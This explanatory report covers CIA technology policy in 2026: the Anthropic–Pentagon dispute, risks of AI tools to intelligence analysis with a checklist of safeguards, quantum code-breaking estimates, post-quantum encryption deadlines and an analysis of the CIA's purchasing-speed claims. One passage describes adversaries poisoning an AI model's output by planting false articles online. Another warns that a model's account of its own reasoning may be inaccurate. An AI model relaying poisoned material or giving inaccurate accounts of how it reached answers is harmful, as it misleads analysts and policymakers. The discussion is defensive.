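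The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's products.

Anthropic went to court to overturn the designation, Insurance Journal reported. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Nguyen argues that NSPM-11's limits on suppliers can only be understood in light of the dispute.

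Whatever the courts decide, the dispute shows why an agency would want a second supplier. If a lawsuit, a presidential order or a bankruptcy makes one model unavailable, officers can switch to another. But the CIA has to authorize and test each additional model, and analysts have to learn where each one tends to fail. Ellis also warned against thinking that any one company is far ahead, according to Legaltech Monitor. Even if he is right, one model may suit a particular job better than another, so the CIA would have to compare them on tasks like its own.

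### Who should set the limits

Nguyen separates two questions in the Anthropic dispute: who controls a model once an agency is using it, and what the agency may do with it. The government's case is stronger on control. If officers were using a model to translate messages from a source trying to leave a hostile country, and the supplier switched it off over a contract dispute, the source could be caught before the dispute was settled. The government also answers to voters and courts for how it uses its tools, in a way that company executives do not.

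The argument about permitted uses is more evenly balanced. The CIA works in secret, so the public and most courts may never learn how it used a model. A supplier's limit is one of the few outside restraints that can apply before any harm is done. The supplier may also know better than anyone that its model is not reliable enough for a certain job. On the other hand, a company cannot see the classified facts behind a decision, and a new owner could change the company's limits. If each supplier set its own limits, an officer's options would depend on which model the officer was using.

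Under a contract, the CIA could run a model on its own computers, where the supplier cannot disable it, and still promise not to use it for certain purposes. NSPM-11 does not clearly forbid such a promise, but a company that insisted on one might fear the termination clause. Horowitz asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. Nguyen would have Congress set the limits, which would at least give every agency and supplier the same rules.

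### How AI can mislead an analyst

An AI tool can mislead an analyst without getting a single fact wrong. Suppose an analyst asks a model why a country has moved troops to its border, and it suggests an exercise, an attempt to intimidate a neighbor, or preparations for an invasion. The analyst spends the day deciding which of the three fits the evidence best, and so never considers the real reason, a mutiny in the border garrison. If the analyst then uses the model to outline, draft and edit the paper, it can introduce the same slant again at each stage.

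Models can also produce clear, confident prose from thin evidence, and people tend to give it too much weight. Speakers at the SCSP event called this automation bias and warned that an adversary could exploit it by poisoning a model's output. For example, a foreign service might plant false articles online where it expects an open-source tool to collect them. Analysts are less likely to catch the resulting errors if they have an hour to finish their work instead of a week.

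AI can also make analysts think more alike. Models tend to give the most common interpretation, whereas intelligence agencies assign people to argue for unlikely ones, because analysts who share an assumption can miss a surprise. If forty analysts consult the same model, a manager may see that they agree without realizing that they all started from the same answer.

Junior analysts may also learn less, since they learn partly from senior colleagues' detailed criticism of their drafts. If a coworker tool tidies a draft first, it may make weak reasoning harder to spot without fixing it, and the analyst may miss that criticism. The CIA hopes that AI will leave more time for mentoring. It may, but managers would have to reserve the time for it.

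*AI and Expertise*, a paper by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret events. An analyst who gives part of the interpretation to a model is delegating it again, possibly without the policymaker's knowledge.

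### "Smart risks" and human decisions

In his June speech, Ratcliffe called for the CIA to take more risks with AI and promised that people would stay in charge. He said the agency would take "smart risks" and not "make perfect the enemy of good", because no approach to new technology is risk-free. He also said that good intelligence will always need good judgment, and that "only people can decide which path to follow".

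Ratcliffe also said that he and other presidential advisers had discussed the most advanced models, and that it "would not be misplaced" to call their capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Insurance Journal combined this phrase with the line about "rewriting the reality of conflict", which in his prepared text was not about AI alone. The comparison shows how much he thinks is at stake, but it is an odd argument for moving fast, because governments place some of their strictest controls on nuclear weapons and do not experiment with them first and correct mistakes later.

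The two halves of his message can be compatible if the CIA takes risks where mistakes do little harm. Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, made roughly this argument at the SCSP event. He wanted analysts to experiment widely with AI but to keep unrefined output away from policymakers. This separation matters because the CIA can correct only the errors it notices. Unlike an update that crashes a computer, a wrong judgment about a foreign leader's intentions may go undetected for years, and the president may act on it in the meantime.

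Neither Ratcliffe nor Ellis has said publicly which decisions humans will make. Insurance Journal noted that NSPM-11 also did not settle how much human involvement AI requires. The same report describes revised Pentagon principles that would let AI take the first step in selecting targets while a person monitors it. Ellis's promise that humans will make the "key decisions" would allow a similar shift in analysis. For example, a tool might sort 4,000 reports and show an analyst only 60. Most people would not call that selection a key decision, even though it determines what the analyst will know.

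### Checks before a draft reaches a policymaker

No public CIA document specifies what a manager must do with an AI draft. The dangers above suggest the following checks, listed roughly in the order of the work.

1. Before opening the model's draft, the analyst writes down a provisional answer and what evidence would change it. Otherwise nobody can tell afterward whether the analyst agreed with the model or simply followed it.

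2. The analyst samples what the tool left out. Reading all 4,000 reports at three minutes each would take 200 hours. Reading the 60 that the tool selected takes three, and reading 200 of the rejected ones takes another ten. If two of those 200 turn out to be relevant, the tool has probably missed about 40 in all, and its selection isn't good enough. The analyst should also ask which databases the tool could not search, since the CIA's data sprint is unfinished.

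3. Someone opens the original report behind every key judgment and confirms that it supports the claim. Names, numbers, dates and the word "not" deserve special attention, as does anything the model translated or read from an image. A summary of the report is not enough, especially if the same model wrote it.

4. The analyst asks the main question again in different words, and puts it to another company's model. A conclusion that changes with the wording needs more work. Agreement between models is only mild reassurance, because they may have learned from much of the same material.

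5. A colleague who has not seen the draft argues for a different explanation, using the evidence and not the model's summary of it.

6. The analyst, not the model, decides whether an event is "likely" and whether confidence is high or low, and can explain why to the manager without consulting the tool.

7. The file records which model and version the analyst used, the instructions, the sources it searched and the passages it wrote. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that AI makes it practical to keep a searchable log of the hypotheses analysts considered and the source biases they weighed, most of which never travels with a finished paper today. The analyst's own notes should be part of it, because a model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not be accurate.

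8. A named person approves the draft and has both the time and the authority to refuse it. If the AI did more than edit, the paper tells the policymaker what it did.

Once events have shown whether the published paper's judgments were right, the manager should review them for errors that the tool introduced or that the analyst would probably have caught without it.

Some papers have to be ready in an hour, which is too little time for any office to do all the checks. For these papers, the manager should keep the third and eighth checks, cut any judgment whose source nobody has had time to read, and tell the policymaker which checks the office skipped.

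## What the CIA is doing about quantum computing

The CIA has published almost nothing about its quantum work. Ratcliffe's prepared text mentions quantum once and names no quantum office, program or budget. Insurance Journal reported that he had vowed to step up the agency's efforts to deploy quantum computing, but that promise isn't in the prepared text, so he made it only if he departed from the text on stage.

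### Research and investments

CIA Labs, the agency's in-house research arm, studies quantum computing among other subjects. The CIA names seven fields in which In-Q-Tel looks for startups on its behalf. Quantum computing is not one of them, though the list ends with "and more".

In-Q-Tel has invested in several quantum computing companies. In May 2026, the Dutch quantum processor maker QuantWare (2026) announced that it was raising $178 million from investors including In-Q-Tel. Intel's venture capital arm and a Dutch firm led the round, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intel’s VC Arm Backs Dutch Chipmaker for Quantum Computers* (2026). The Quantum Insider's *Top Quantum Computing Investors in 2026* (2026) lists earlier investments in Infleqtion; Quantum Brilliance, which builds diamond-based machines that work at room temperature; and Lightsynq, which the quantum computer maker IonQ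 bought in June 2025. In-Q-Tel has also backed Q-CTRL, whose software reduces errors in quantum computers, according to Defense Daily's *In-Q-Tel Invests In Quantum Computing Firm*.

These investments are only modest evidence that quantum computing is a CIA priority, because In-Q-Tel also works for other agencies, and its October agreement with the Pentagon covers quantum technology too.

Other parts of the government have announced much more. On the day Ratcliffe spoke, the NSA's research laboratory and the Army launched a program to speed up American quantum computing (Ligon, 2026, *NSA, DEVCOM Army Research Office Launch QuantumEAGLe Initiative*). In May the Department of Commerce (2026) signed letters of intent to give nine quantum companies $2.013 billion. The White House's executive order of 22 June, *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), assigns quantum tasks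 to the Director of National Intelligence, the NSA, the Pentagon and several civilian departments, but does not name the CIA. The agency may have a classified program, but on the public evidence, quantum computing is a research interest at the CIA and not a reason for the reorganization.

### What a quantum computer does

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which are physical systems such as atoms or tiny superconducting circuits. A qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures it, and the result is always either 0 or 1.

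A quantum computer therefore can't try every answer at once and report the best. Its program has to make the wrong answers cancel out, so that the measurement probably gives a right one. Researchers know how to do this for only some kinds of problem. The CIA would do better with ordinary computers for sorting reports or translating recordings.

Quantum technology has three main uses for an intelligence service. Large quantum computers could break widely used encryption and simulate molecules and materials. Quantum sensors can measure time, motion and magnetic fields very precisely.

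### Why factoring threatens encryption

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never shared a secret agree on a key over an open line. They then use that key to encrypt their messages with a faster method, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Public-key methods also produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a software update.

RSA, one of the main public-key methods, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. In RSA-2048 the product is 2,048 binary digits long. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) puts the best attack by ordinary computers at about 2<sup>112</sup> operations. At a billion billion operations a second, that would take more than 160 million years.

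In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a much faster way to factor numbers on a quantum computer. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can start with the number 7 and divide each of its powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern is four steps long. The remainder halfway through the pattern is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. The method is the same for larger numbers, though they need a little more arithmetic at the end, and some starting numbers don't work.

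For RSA-2048, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can find its length by making the wrong lengths cancel out. A version of Shor's method also breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other common public-key type. Longer keys do not solve the problem for either type, according to the NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024). AES with 256-bit keys remains on the NSA's approved list.

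### How large a machine it would take

Today's qubits make too many mistakes for such a long calculation. Several designs assume hardware that makes about one error in a thousand operations, but *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) says breaking RSA-2048 requires fewer than one in ten trillion. Engineers can close that gap by spreading one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and constantly correcting errors.

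The estimated number of physical qubits needed has dropped sharply. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå put it at 20 million in 2019, and Gidney lowered it to fewer than one million in 2025. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) reduced it again with more efficient error correction. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues reduced it further in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), using superconducting qubits that strongly resist one of the two main kinds of error.

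| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | About 5 days |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days |

*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives a range of about 67,000 to 102,000 qubits for machines built from atoms, depending on how much of the work runs in parallel.

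Existing machines are much smaller. QuantWare called its planned 10,000-qubit design 100 times larger than the state of the art, which implies that today's machines have about 100 qubits. Companies have built chips with more, including a 1,121-qubit chip that IBM announced in 2023, but unreliable qubits are of little use for this task, even in large numbers. By QuantWare's measure, even the lowest estimate in the table is over 200 times the size of today's machines.

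The lowest estimates also depend on the hardware that is hardest to build. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that builds cat qubits, assume that each cat qubit can go about 100 years without one kind of error, far longer than any time measured so far. If each could go only an hour, they would need about 45,000 qubits. The Pinnacle design needs each qubit to connect to ten others. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a simpler machine with half a million qubits, enough to break elliptic-curve keys, may be easier to build than a smaller, more intricate one.

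The estimates could keep falling even if the hardware doesn't improve. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used AI to redesign the calculation and cut the number of Toffolis, its most demanding operations, by up to 78.6 percent from Gidney's 2025 design. Their version with fewer than a billion Toffolis needs more logical qubits (2,433 against Gidney's 1,435), so it reduces the work more than the size of the machine.

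If the United States builds a code-breaking machine, the NSA is more likely than the CIA to run it, since the NSA already intercepts foreign communications. The CIA could still benefit from what the NSA decrypts.

### Sensors and simulation

Quantum sensors are closer to practical use. A drone whose satellite signal is jammed could use them to find its position, either by measuring its own movement or by comparing small variations in the Earth's magnetic field with a map. The Pentagon's innovation unit expects to invest up to $200 million in quantum sensing and timing within a year, according to the National Quantum Initiative's *Department of War Announces Initiative to Revolutionize ISR via Quantum Sensing*. The June order on quantum innovation directs the Pentagon to choose at least three sensor projects and field the sensors by 30 September 2028.

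In April 2026 the New York Post reported that the CIA had used "Ghost Murmur", a quantum device said to detect heartbeats from far away, to find the F-15E crewman in Iran. Trump and Ratcliffe had hinted at special technology the day before. The claim is probably false. Scientific American's *Is the ‘Ghost Murmur’ quantum device possible?* quotes physicists who explain why the device almost certainly couldn't work. The heart's magnetic field is barely detectable 10 centimeters from its source. At one meter it is a thousandth as strong, and at one kilometer about a trillionth. The airman was carrying a survival beacon, which is a simpler explanation for how he was found.

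Simulation would probably help the CIA less directly. Molecules and materials follow quantum rules that are hard to model exactly on ordinary computers. A full description of 50 interacting particles with two possible states each can take about a quadrillion numbers, and each additional particle doubles the total. A quantum computer follows the same rules as the particles, so it could avoid much of that work. An analyst might use the results to judge whether a foreign laboratory's new battery or explosive could perform as claimed. The June order includes a plan to put at least one quantum computer for scientific research in an Energy Department facility, so the CIA might get such results without owning a machine.

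### Replacing the encryption

The defensive work can't wait until an adversary has a quantum computer, because the adversary can copy encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an order issued on the same day in June, cites this danger as a reason to change encryption. The replacements, known as post-quantum or quantum-resistant encryption, run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems that experts believe neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve efficiently.

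An agency starts by listing where it uses vulnerable encryption. NSPM-12, the cybersecurity memorandum of June 2026, already requires agencies to update an inventory of their national security systems every year, but they also have to find the encryption within each system. It may be in a web browser, a login card, a radio or the program that checks software updates. By March 2027, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must publish guidance on what a list of a product's encryption should contain, which would let software do some of the searching.

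The agency then ranks its secrets by how long they must stay secret. The route of tomorrow's flight may not matter next week, but exposing a source's name could still get someone killed decades from now. The links that carry the longest-lived secrets should generally move first, but the agency also has to start early on some old equipment because it will take so long to replace.

Finally, the agency moves each system to the new algorithms and turns off the old ones. The NSA requires ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on keys and generally ML-DSA-87 for signatures. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026), an NSA presentation, explains why turning off the old algorithms matters. If 99 percent of devices can use the new method for agreeing on keys, about 98 percent of the connections between them are safe, because both ends have to support it. But as long as the network accepts even one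 vulnerable identity, an intruder can forge it and log in.

Most intelligence systems count as national security systems, which have the following default deadlines. Particular products may have their own timetables.

| Deadline | Requirement for national security systems |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must be quantum-resistant |
| End of 2030 | All equipment must be able to use the new encryption |
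| End of 2031 | All systems must use it |

Civilian agencies have separate deadlines for their most important systems: the end of 2030 for agreeing on keys and the end of 2031 for signatures. The NSA's director must send the president a first report on the national security systems by 19 December 2026, but the order doesn't require the report to be made public. As the CIA's cybersecurity directorate, DMS would presumably do much of the agency's own work. The CIA has not said how much progress it has made.

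### A name that must stay secret until 2056

Suppose that in December 2026 a CIA officer sends a message identifying a source whose name must stay secret for 30 years. The connection uses elliptic-curve cryptography to set up its encryption key. A foreign intelligence service copies the traffic but can't read it.

If that service gets a working quantum computer in 2040, it can learn the name 16 years too early. Meeting the 2031 deadline wouldn't help, because the CIA can't change the encryption on a copy it doesn't control. If the agency kept using the old link until the end of 2031, the last message sent over it would need protection until the end of 2061. The secret's safety would then depend on no adversary being able to build such a computer for 35 years, which is five years to finish the migration plus 30 to keep the secret.

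Moving this link in January 2027 would confine the damage to messages sent before then. The CIA could only work out which sources those messages exposed and plan how to protect them.

The foreign service would still have to choose its targets. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that their machine would take about an hour to break an elliptic-curve key, so it could break about 8,500 a year, and a well-run link uses a new key for every session. The service would probably give priority to traffic from a suspected CIA office. The example applies to links that depend on public-key encryption. The CIA may already protect its most sensitive links with secret keys delivered in advance, which Shor's method can't recover.

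### What a six-month purchase can buy

Replacement encryption software suits the CIA's six-month goal fairly well because the agency can name the algorithms it needs, several companies can offer them, and testers can check each product against a published standard. The Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) expects the transition to be "largely transparent" for cloud services, but says that complicated weapon systems are likely to take a long time and cost a lot. CIA devices with encryption built into the hardware could also be slow and expensive to change, because the agency might have to replace every unit in the field.

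Government testing could also delay purchases beyond the six-month target. National security systems typically need encryption modules that a federal laboratory program has validated. *The 2027 Procurement Gate* cites an average validation time of 579 days in early 2024, or about 19 months. That figure is old, and the White House has ordered changes to speed up validation. Even so, the CIA would be wise to choose a product that has already been validated.

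The CIA should also be wary of companies selling quantum hardware as the solution. One example is quantum key distribution, which uses particles of light to share encryption keys. The Pentagon says in its strategy that this technology may introduce new security risks, and rules it out for protecting the department's systems.

Buying a quantum computer within six months makes much less sense. The CIA would have to choose among superconducting circuits, atoms and other designs before anyone knows which will work at scale, and the machine it received could not break RSA-2048. Research at CIA Labs, rented computer time and In-Q-Tel's investments let the agency learn about the field without committing to one design. The White House gave the Energy Department 180 days just to explore what the planned science machine might cost and how long it would take to deliver.

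## How to tell whether buying now takes six months

Between June and September 2026, three senior CIA officials gave figures that all suggest the agency now buys technology much faster. The CIA has probably become faster, since it has cut reviews that used to delay purchases. But one official gave a goal and a count, another an average, and the third a count that could mean two things. The agency has not published the data behind any of these figures, so it is too early to say that a typical purchase takes six months.

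### The claims in order

| Date of claim | Official | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | Ratcliffe, director | Before 2025: up to 24 months to buy, then at least nine for the security assessment |
| 30 June 2026 | Ratcliffe | Now: a goal of completing most acquisitions within six months, and nearly 400 acquisitions in six months |
| 27 August 2026 | Fragogiannis, procurement chief | An average of about six months, down from two to three years |
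| 8 September 2026 | Ellis, deputy director | A six-month target, and more than 400 purchases "within that period" |

The old figures add up to about 33 months, though Ratcliffe said the whole process "often took three years or more". He called 24 months the average time for buying, but also said that buying took "as long as" that, which suggests an upper limit. If it was the limit, ordinary purchases were already quicker than he implied, and the reform has saved less time.

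The Record reported that he had already cut the time from nearly three years to roughly six months, although his prepared text still called six months a goal. Eight weeks later, AFCEA quoted Fragogiannis as saying that the agency had brought its average down to "about six months", from two to three years "about a year and a half ago", which is roughly when Ratcliffe took office. GovCIO Media, covering the same panel, dates the drop from her own arrival in November 2025. Such a large drop in under ten months would be remarkable, because some purchases begun under the old two-year timeline should still have been finishing.

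Ellis's figure, which CyberScoop paraphrased, could mean that more than 400 purchases each took six months or less. It could also mean that the CIA made more than 400 purchases over six months, as Ratcliffe had said in June. The second reading seems more likely because his number is so close to Ratcliffe's. At the June rate of about 65 a month, a running total since January would have reached roughly 550 by the day Ellis spoke. If he meant purchases that met the target, he didn't say how many missed it.

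### Why the numbers don't confirm one another

Ratcliffe's goal is about "most" acquisitions, so the CIA meets it if more than half finish within six months, even if the average is much longer. If six of ten purchases take 3 months and four take 24, the agency has met the goal, but the average is more than 11 months. The agency can also miss the goal with an average just under six months, as it would if four purchases took 1 month and six took 9.

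The count of completed purchases is even less informative about speed, because it doesn't show how long each one took. In a steady system, the number of purchases in progress equals the number completed each month multiplied by the average number of months each takes. An agency that completes 400 every six months could have 400 in progress that take six months each, or 1,600 that take two years each. Someone inside the CIA could roughly estimate the average time by dividing the number of purchases in progress by the number completed each month.

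The count can also jump without new purchases moving any faster. Fragogiannis said that about 90 percent of acquisitions no longer need the old reviews. If 150 purchases were waiting for a review when the CIA abolished it, all of them could have been completed in the next few weeks, including some started in 2024. Completions would rise for a few months and then fall back. Ratcliffe said 400 acquisitions would previously have taken several years, but he gave no earlier annual totals, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

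The Acquisition Framework also did not produce all 400 purchases. MeriTalk reported that the CIA completed them under the framework, but a six-month period ending on 30 June begins around New Year, almost six weeks before the CIA announced the framework. Fragogiannis may have introduced some of the new methods earlier, but many of the purchases must have begun under the old rules, unless nearly all of them were very quick.

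### What counts as a purchase

The CIA has not said whether its figures include renewals. Renewing a software license can take a few weeks, because the agency has already vetted the company and tested the product. If 200 renewals took one month each and 200 new products took 11 months each, the average would be six months, but a startup selling to the CIA for the first time would still wait almost a year.

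Ratcliffe's old and new figures also seem to cover different kinds of purchases. The 24 months applied to new technology "at the enterprise level" (for the whole agency), while the six-month goal covers "most acquisitions". Buying a mapping program for one office probably never took two years. A fair comparison would need either the new time for agency-wide technology or the old time for all acquisitions.

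Contract value also matters, because the 90 percent of acquisitions that now skip the old reviews could account for very little of the money. If 360 purchases cost $50,000 each and 40 cost $10 million each, the small ones make up 90 percent of the purchases but only about 4 percent of the spending. The large contracts are likely to include the systems that thousands of officers depend on, which are the ones Ratcliffe complained about. The CIA may still have good reason to keep reviewing those contracts.

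The largest uncertainty is still whether the six months include the security assessment. In February, the CIA promised to bring technology into use faster but gave no number, and the later figures are for acquisitions. Ellis's "before" figure, according to CyberScoop, was how long it took to bring technology into use, while his target was for acquiring it.

| Comparison | Before | Now | Reduction |
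|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase time only | 24 months | 6 months | 75% |
| Time to use, if a nine-month assessment still follows | 33 months | 15 months | 55% |
| Time to use, if six months includes the assessment | 33 months | 6 months | 82% |
| Old time to use against new purchase time | 33 months | 6 months | 82%, but misleading |

The last two rows show the same numbers, but an officer gets a tool 27 months sooner than before in one case and only 18 months sooner in the other. An official who says the process has gone "from nearly three years to six months" could be describing either case.

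The length of a purchase depends on which dates are counted. In the earlier example of the translation startup, the CIA signed the contract six months after stating the need, and officers could use the tool 15 months after stating it. If the CIA asked for formal offers two months after stating the need, an official could also truthfully say the purchase took four months. An office under pressure to meet a target could shorten the count by waiting to record the need until it was nearly ready to sign.

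### Why early figures look too good

In the early months of any reform, the completed purchases are mostly the easy ones, because they finish fastest. The slow ones are still open, so they are missing from the average purchase time.

Suppose an agency begins 80 purchases on the first day of every month, starting in January. Half take 4 months and half take 14, so the true average is 9. By the end of August, it has these results:

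| Month of start | Begun | Finished | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| June to August | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Total | 640 | 200 | 440 |

Each of the 200 finished purchases took 4 months, and all 320 of the slow purchases are among the 440 still open. The agency could therefore truthfully announce an average of 4 months without hiding anything, even though the real average is more than twice as long.

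The first slow purchases finish at the end of the following February. From then on, the purchases completed in any one month took an average of 9 months. But if the agency averages all purchases completed since the beginning, the error lasts much longer. That average is 4.8 months at the end of February and only 6.9 months at the end of the next August.

Sorting the purchases by start date gives a better answer much sooner. By the end of the first August, all 240 purchases started in January, February and March have had six months to finish, and 120 have finished. The agency could already see that only half were meeting a six-month target.

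The CIA's framework was 141 days old on 30 June, or less than five months, so any purchase begun and finished under it by then had automatically met the six-month goal. When Fragogiannis spoke on 27 August, no purchase begun under the framework could have taken more than 199 days, or about six and a half months. If her average covered only those purchases, it could hardly have been much above six months, even if the reform was going badly.

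Her average is much better evidence if it covered everything the CIA finished in 2026. Some purchases started in 2024 must have finished this year, and they would have raised the average. If one in ten took 24 months, for example, the rest would have to average four months for the overall average to be six. Fragogiannis mentioned going through "a significant amount of acquisition information", so the CIA may well have the start and finish dates needed to calculate the average both ways.

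### The figures that would settle it

The CIA could answer most of these questions with a short table that separates new products from renewals and large contracts from small ones.

| Figure | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Median purchase time, by month of start | Does a typical purchase meet the goal? |
| Time within which 90 percent finish, by month of start | How long do the slowest tenth take? |
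| Time to use for the same purchases | Do officers get tools sooner? |
| Share in daily use a year after signing | Did the CIA buy things that officers needed? |
| Share canceled, before and after signing | Do abandoned purchases make the average look better? |
| Security failures after authorization | Did faster approval miss dangers? |
| The same figures for 2024 | How much has changed? |

The average time for completed purchases leaves out cancellations. If an agency begins 100 purchases, completes 60 in five months each, and gives up on the other 40 after a year, that average is five months, even though 40 requests went unfilled. Some cancellations are reasonable, such as when a short trial shows that a product doesn't work, but canceling after the CIA has paid for a three-year license can waste money.

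A product can also arrive on time and go unused. Tammy Griffith of the NSA told the August panel that when her agency tests new products with staff, some object that the product doesn't fit how they work. AFCEA reported her answer as "Your job needs to evolve." She may often be right, but an agency that buys quickly without persuading its staff will end up with licenses nobody uses. Counting daily users instead of contracts would reveal this problem.

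The number of security failures is the hardest figure to interpret. Serious failures are rare and may take years to discover, so a first year with few reported failures would prove little. Better monitoring can also raise the number by detecting more of them. The CIA would have to compare products of similar kinds and ages.

By 9 February 2027, every purchase begun in the framework's first six months will have had at least six months to finish, so the CIA could calculate what share met the goal. Assessing the slowest purchases will take longer, because the first ones begun under the framework won't reach the old 24-month mark until February 2028.

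### How other buyers compare

Other agencies' published times are not directly comparable, because each one ends at a different point.

| Buyer | Published time | What has happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Six months | The agency has completed an acquisition, which it has not defined |
| Defense Innovation Unit | 12 to 24 months | A military partner has a prototype, and the company may have a chance of further sales |
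| Pentagon's critical technologies office, with In-Q-Tel | 12 months | A prototype has reached a field evaluation |

The Pentagon figures come from the CIA's page for companies and Newsroom America. Neither is an audited result, and the 12 months is only a target. If the CIA's security assessments still take nine months, its total is 15 months, well inside the Defense Innovation Unit's range. Without those nine months, the CIA looks two to four times as fast as the unit. The unit's time also includes building or adapting a prototype, which the CIA can skip when it buys a finished product.

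The government's standard measure for ordinary contracts, procurement acquisition lead time, runs from the request for offers to the award. It leaves out the weeks or months an agency spends deciding what it wants. *An Analysis of Procurement Acquisition Lead Time (PALT) and Acquisition Lead Time* (Ortiz, Fang and Ledesma, 2022) treats that measure and acquisition lead time as separate subjects of study at the Pentagon. The CIA could publish its own definition of the six months without revealing what it buys.

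Congress has also pressed for faster buying. In November 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticized the "lagging pace of acquisitions" of innovative technology. The statement concerned the armed forces, but the CIA faces much the same political pressure, and officials have an incentive to report good news early.

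### What auditors have found

The closest public audit evidence is about security clearances, where agencies also report their own speed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined data that ODNI uses to oversee clearances across the government. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that more than 60 percent of the fiscal 2024 data it reviewed was inaccurate or incomplete. ODNI lacked accurate and complete data on how long clearances took, among other things. In a 2026 letter, GAO said ODNI had still not fixed the problem.

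The audit did not examine the CIA's purchasing records, which may be better because one procurement office oversees them, while ODNI has to combine figures from many agencies. But the audit shows how an official can quote a processing time in good faith and be wrong. In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate Intelligence Committee shared GAO's concern that ODNI neither gave agencies adequate guidance on checking their data nor reviewed the data properly itself. An auditor of the CIA's six-month figure would have to start with the same basic work of comparing the dates in a sample of contract files with those in the database.

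Reports also disagree about whether clearances are getting faster. The committee said that clearances for new staff had become timelier. GAO, in another 2026 report, found that agencies had missed their time goals for nearly every phase and that initial Top Secret clearances took longer on average in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2022. Both may be right if the improvement is recent or affects only part of the process. Clearance delays could cancel out much of the benefit of faster contracting for a new supplier.

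The intelligence agencies' financial records are also weak. Congress has required annual audited financial statements from them since 2014, but only one has ever received a clean audit, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Financial audits don't measure how fast an agency buys, but an agency that can't fully account for its contracts and payments may have trouble proving when it signed or canceled a contract.

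The CIA's controls failed badly in the case of David Rush, the officer behind the $194 million fraud mentioned earlier. The New York Sun's *CIA Faces Reckoning Over Officer Who Built a Phantom Spy Program* reported that Rush had worked in intelligence for 17 years and put the value of the gold at his home at $40 million. McClallen's *CIA Executive Pleads Guilty to $194 Million Fraud, Including 298 Gold Bars* (2026) reported Rush's guilty plea in October. The case appears unrelated to the faster purchasing, but it is a reason to ask which reviews the agency has dropped, since some reviews that look like red tape also make it harder to bill the government for an invented program.

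### Who can check the CIA

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the best access because they authorize the CIA's budget, receive classified reports and can question its officials in private. They could ask for the start and finish dates of every purchase since 2024 and work out the median. But members usually can't tell the public what they learn. The Senate committee's public report on its 2027 bill does not mention how long the CIA's purchases take. The classified annex may mention it, but only the president, the appropriations committees and senators can normally read that.

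The CIA's inspector general can audit the agency, including its contract files. The office may be best placed to test the six-month claim, because its staff can follow a purchase from the first request until an officer can use the technology. The director can block an audit to protect vital national security interests, but has to explain the decision to the intelligence committees. Most of the inspector general's reports are classified.

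GAO is more independent of the CIA but has less access. It can sue most agencies for withholding records, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. In practice, GAO needs the CIA's cooperation or strong backing from Congress. The Senate committee gave it such backing when it directed GAO to audit how the intelligence agencies help screen visa applications from Chinese students and researchers, and to brief the committee within 180 days. The committee could order a similar audit of how long the CIA's purchases take.

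### The bills of 2026 and the November elections

The public measures before Congress in 2026 were mostly about fraud and budgets. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its version of the annual intelligence bill on 20 July. The bill, which cites the Rush case, would forbid the intelligence agencies from concealing financial information from the congressional intelligence committees. Federal News Network reported that, according to the bill, a "significant" amount of spending does not appear in the budget documents the agencies send to Congress. The bill would require a full and accurate cost for each program and better business systems for tracking funding decisions. Those systems could make purchase times easier to calculate if the agencies also used them to record when each need arose.

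The House bill would also give law enforcement powers to the inspector general for all the intelligence agencies, whose office is separate from the CIA's own inspector general. Christopher Fox, who holds the wider post, argued in a statement for a closed meeting on 24 June that the lack of these powers had held back oversight. The powers would be more useful for investigating theft than for checking the dates of purchases.

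*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Rose, 2026), proposed by a Tennessee congressman, would require a more direct review of CIA purchasing. The CIA's inspector general would have two years to report on any failures in procurement approvals and internal controls behind the gold theft. The report would be posted on the CIA's website, and the inspector general would brief the press. It would not measure how long purchases take, but it could show the public which approvals failed to stop Rush, and therefore which ones the CIA should be cautious about removing.

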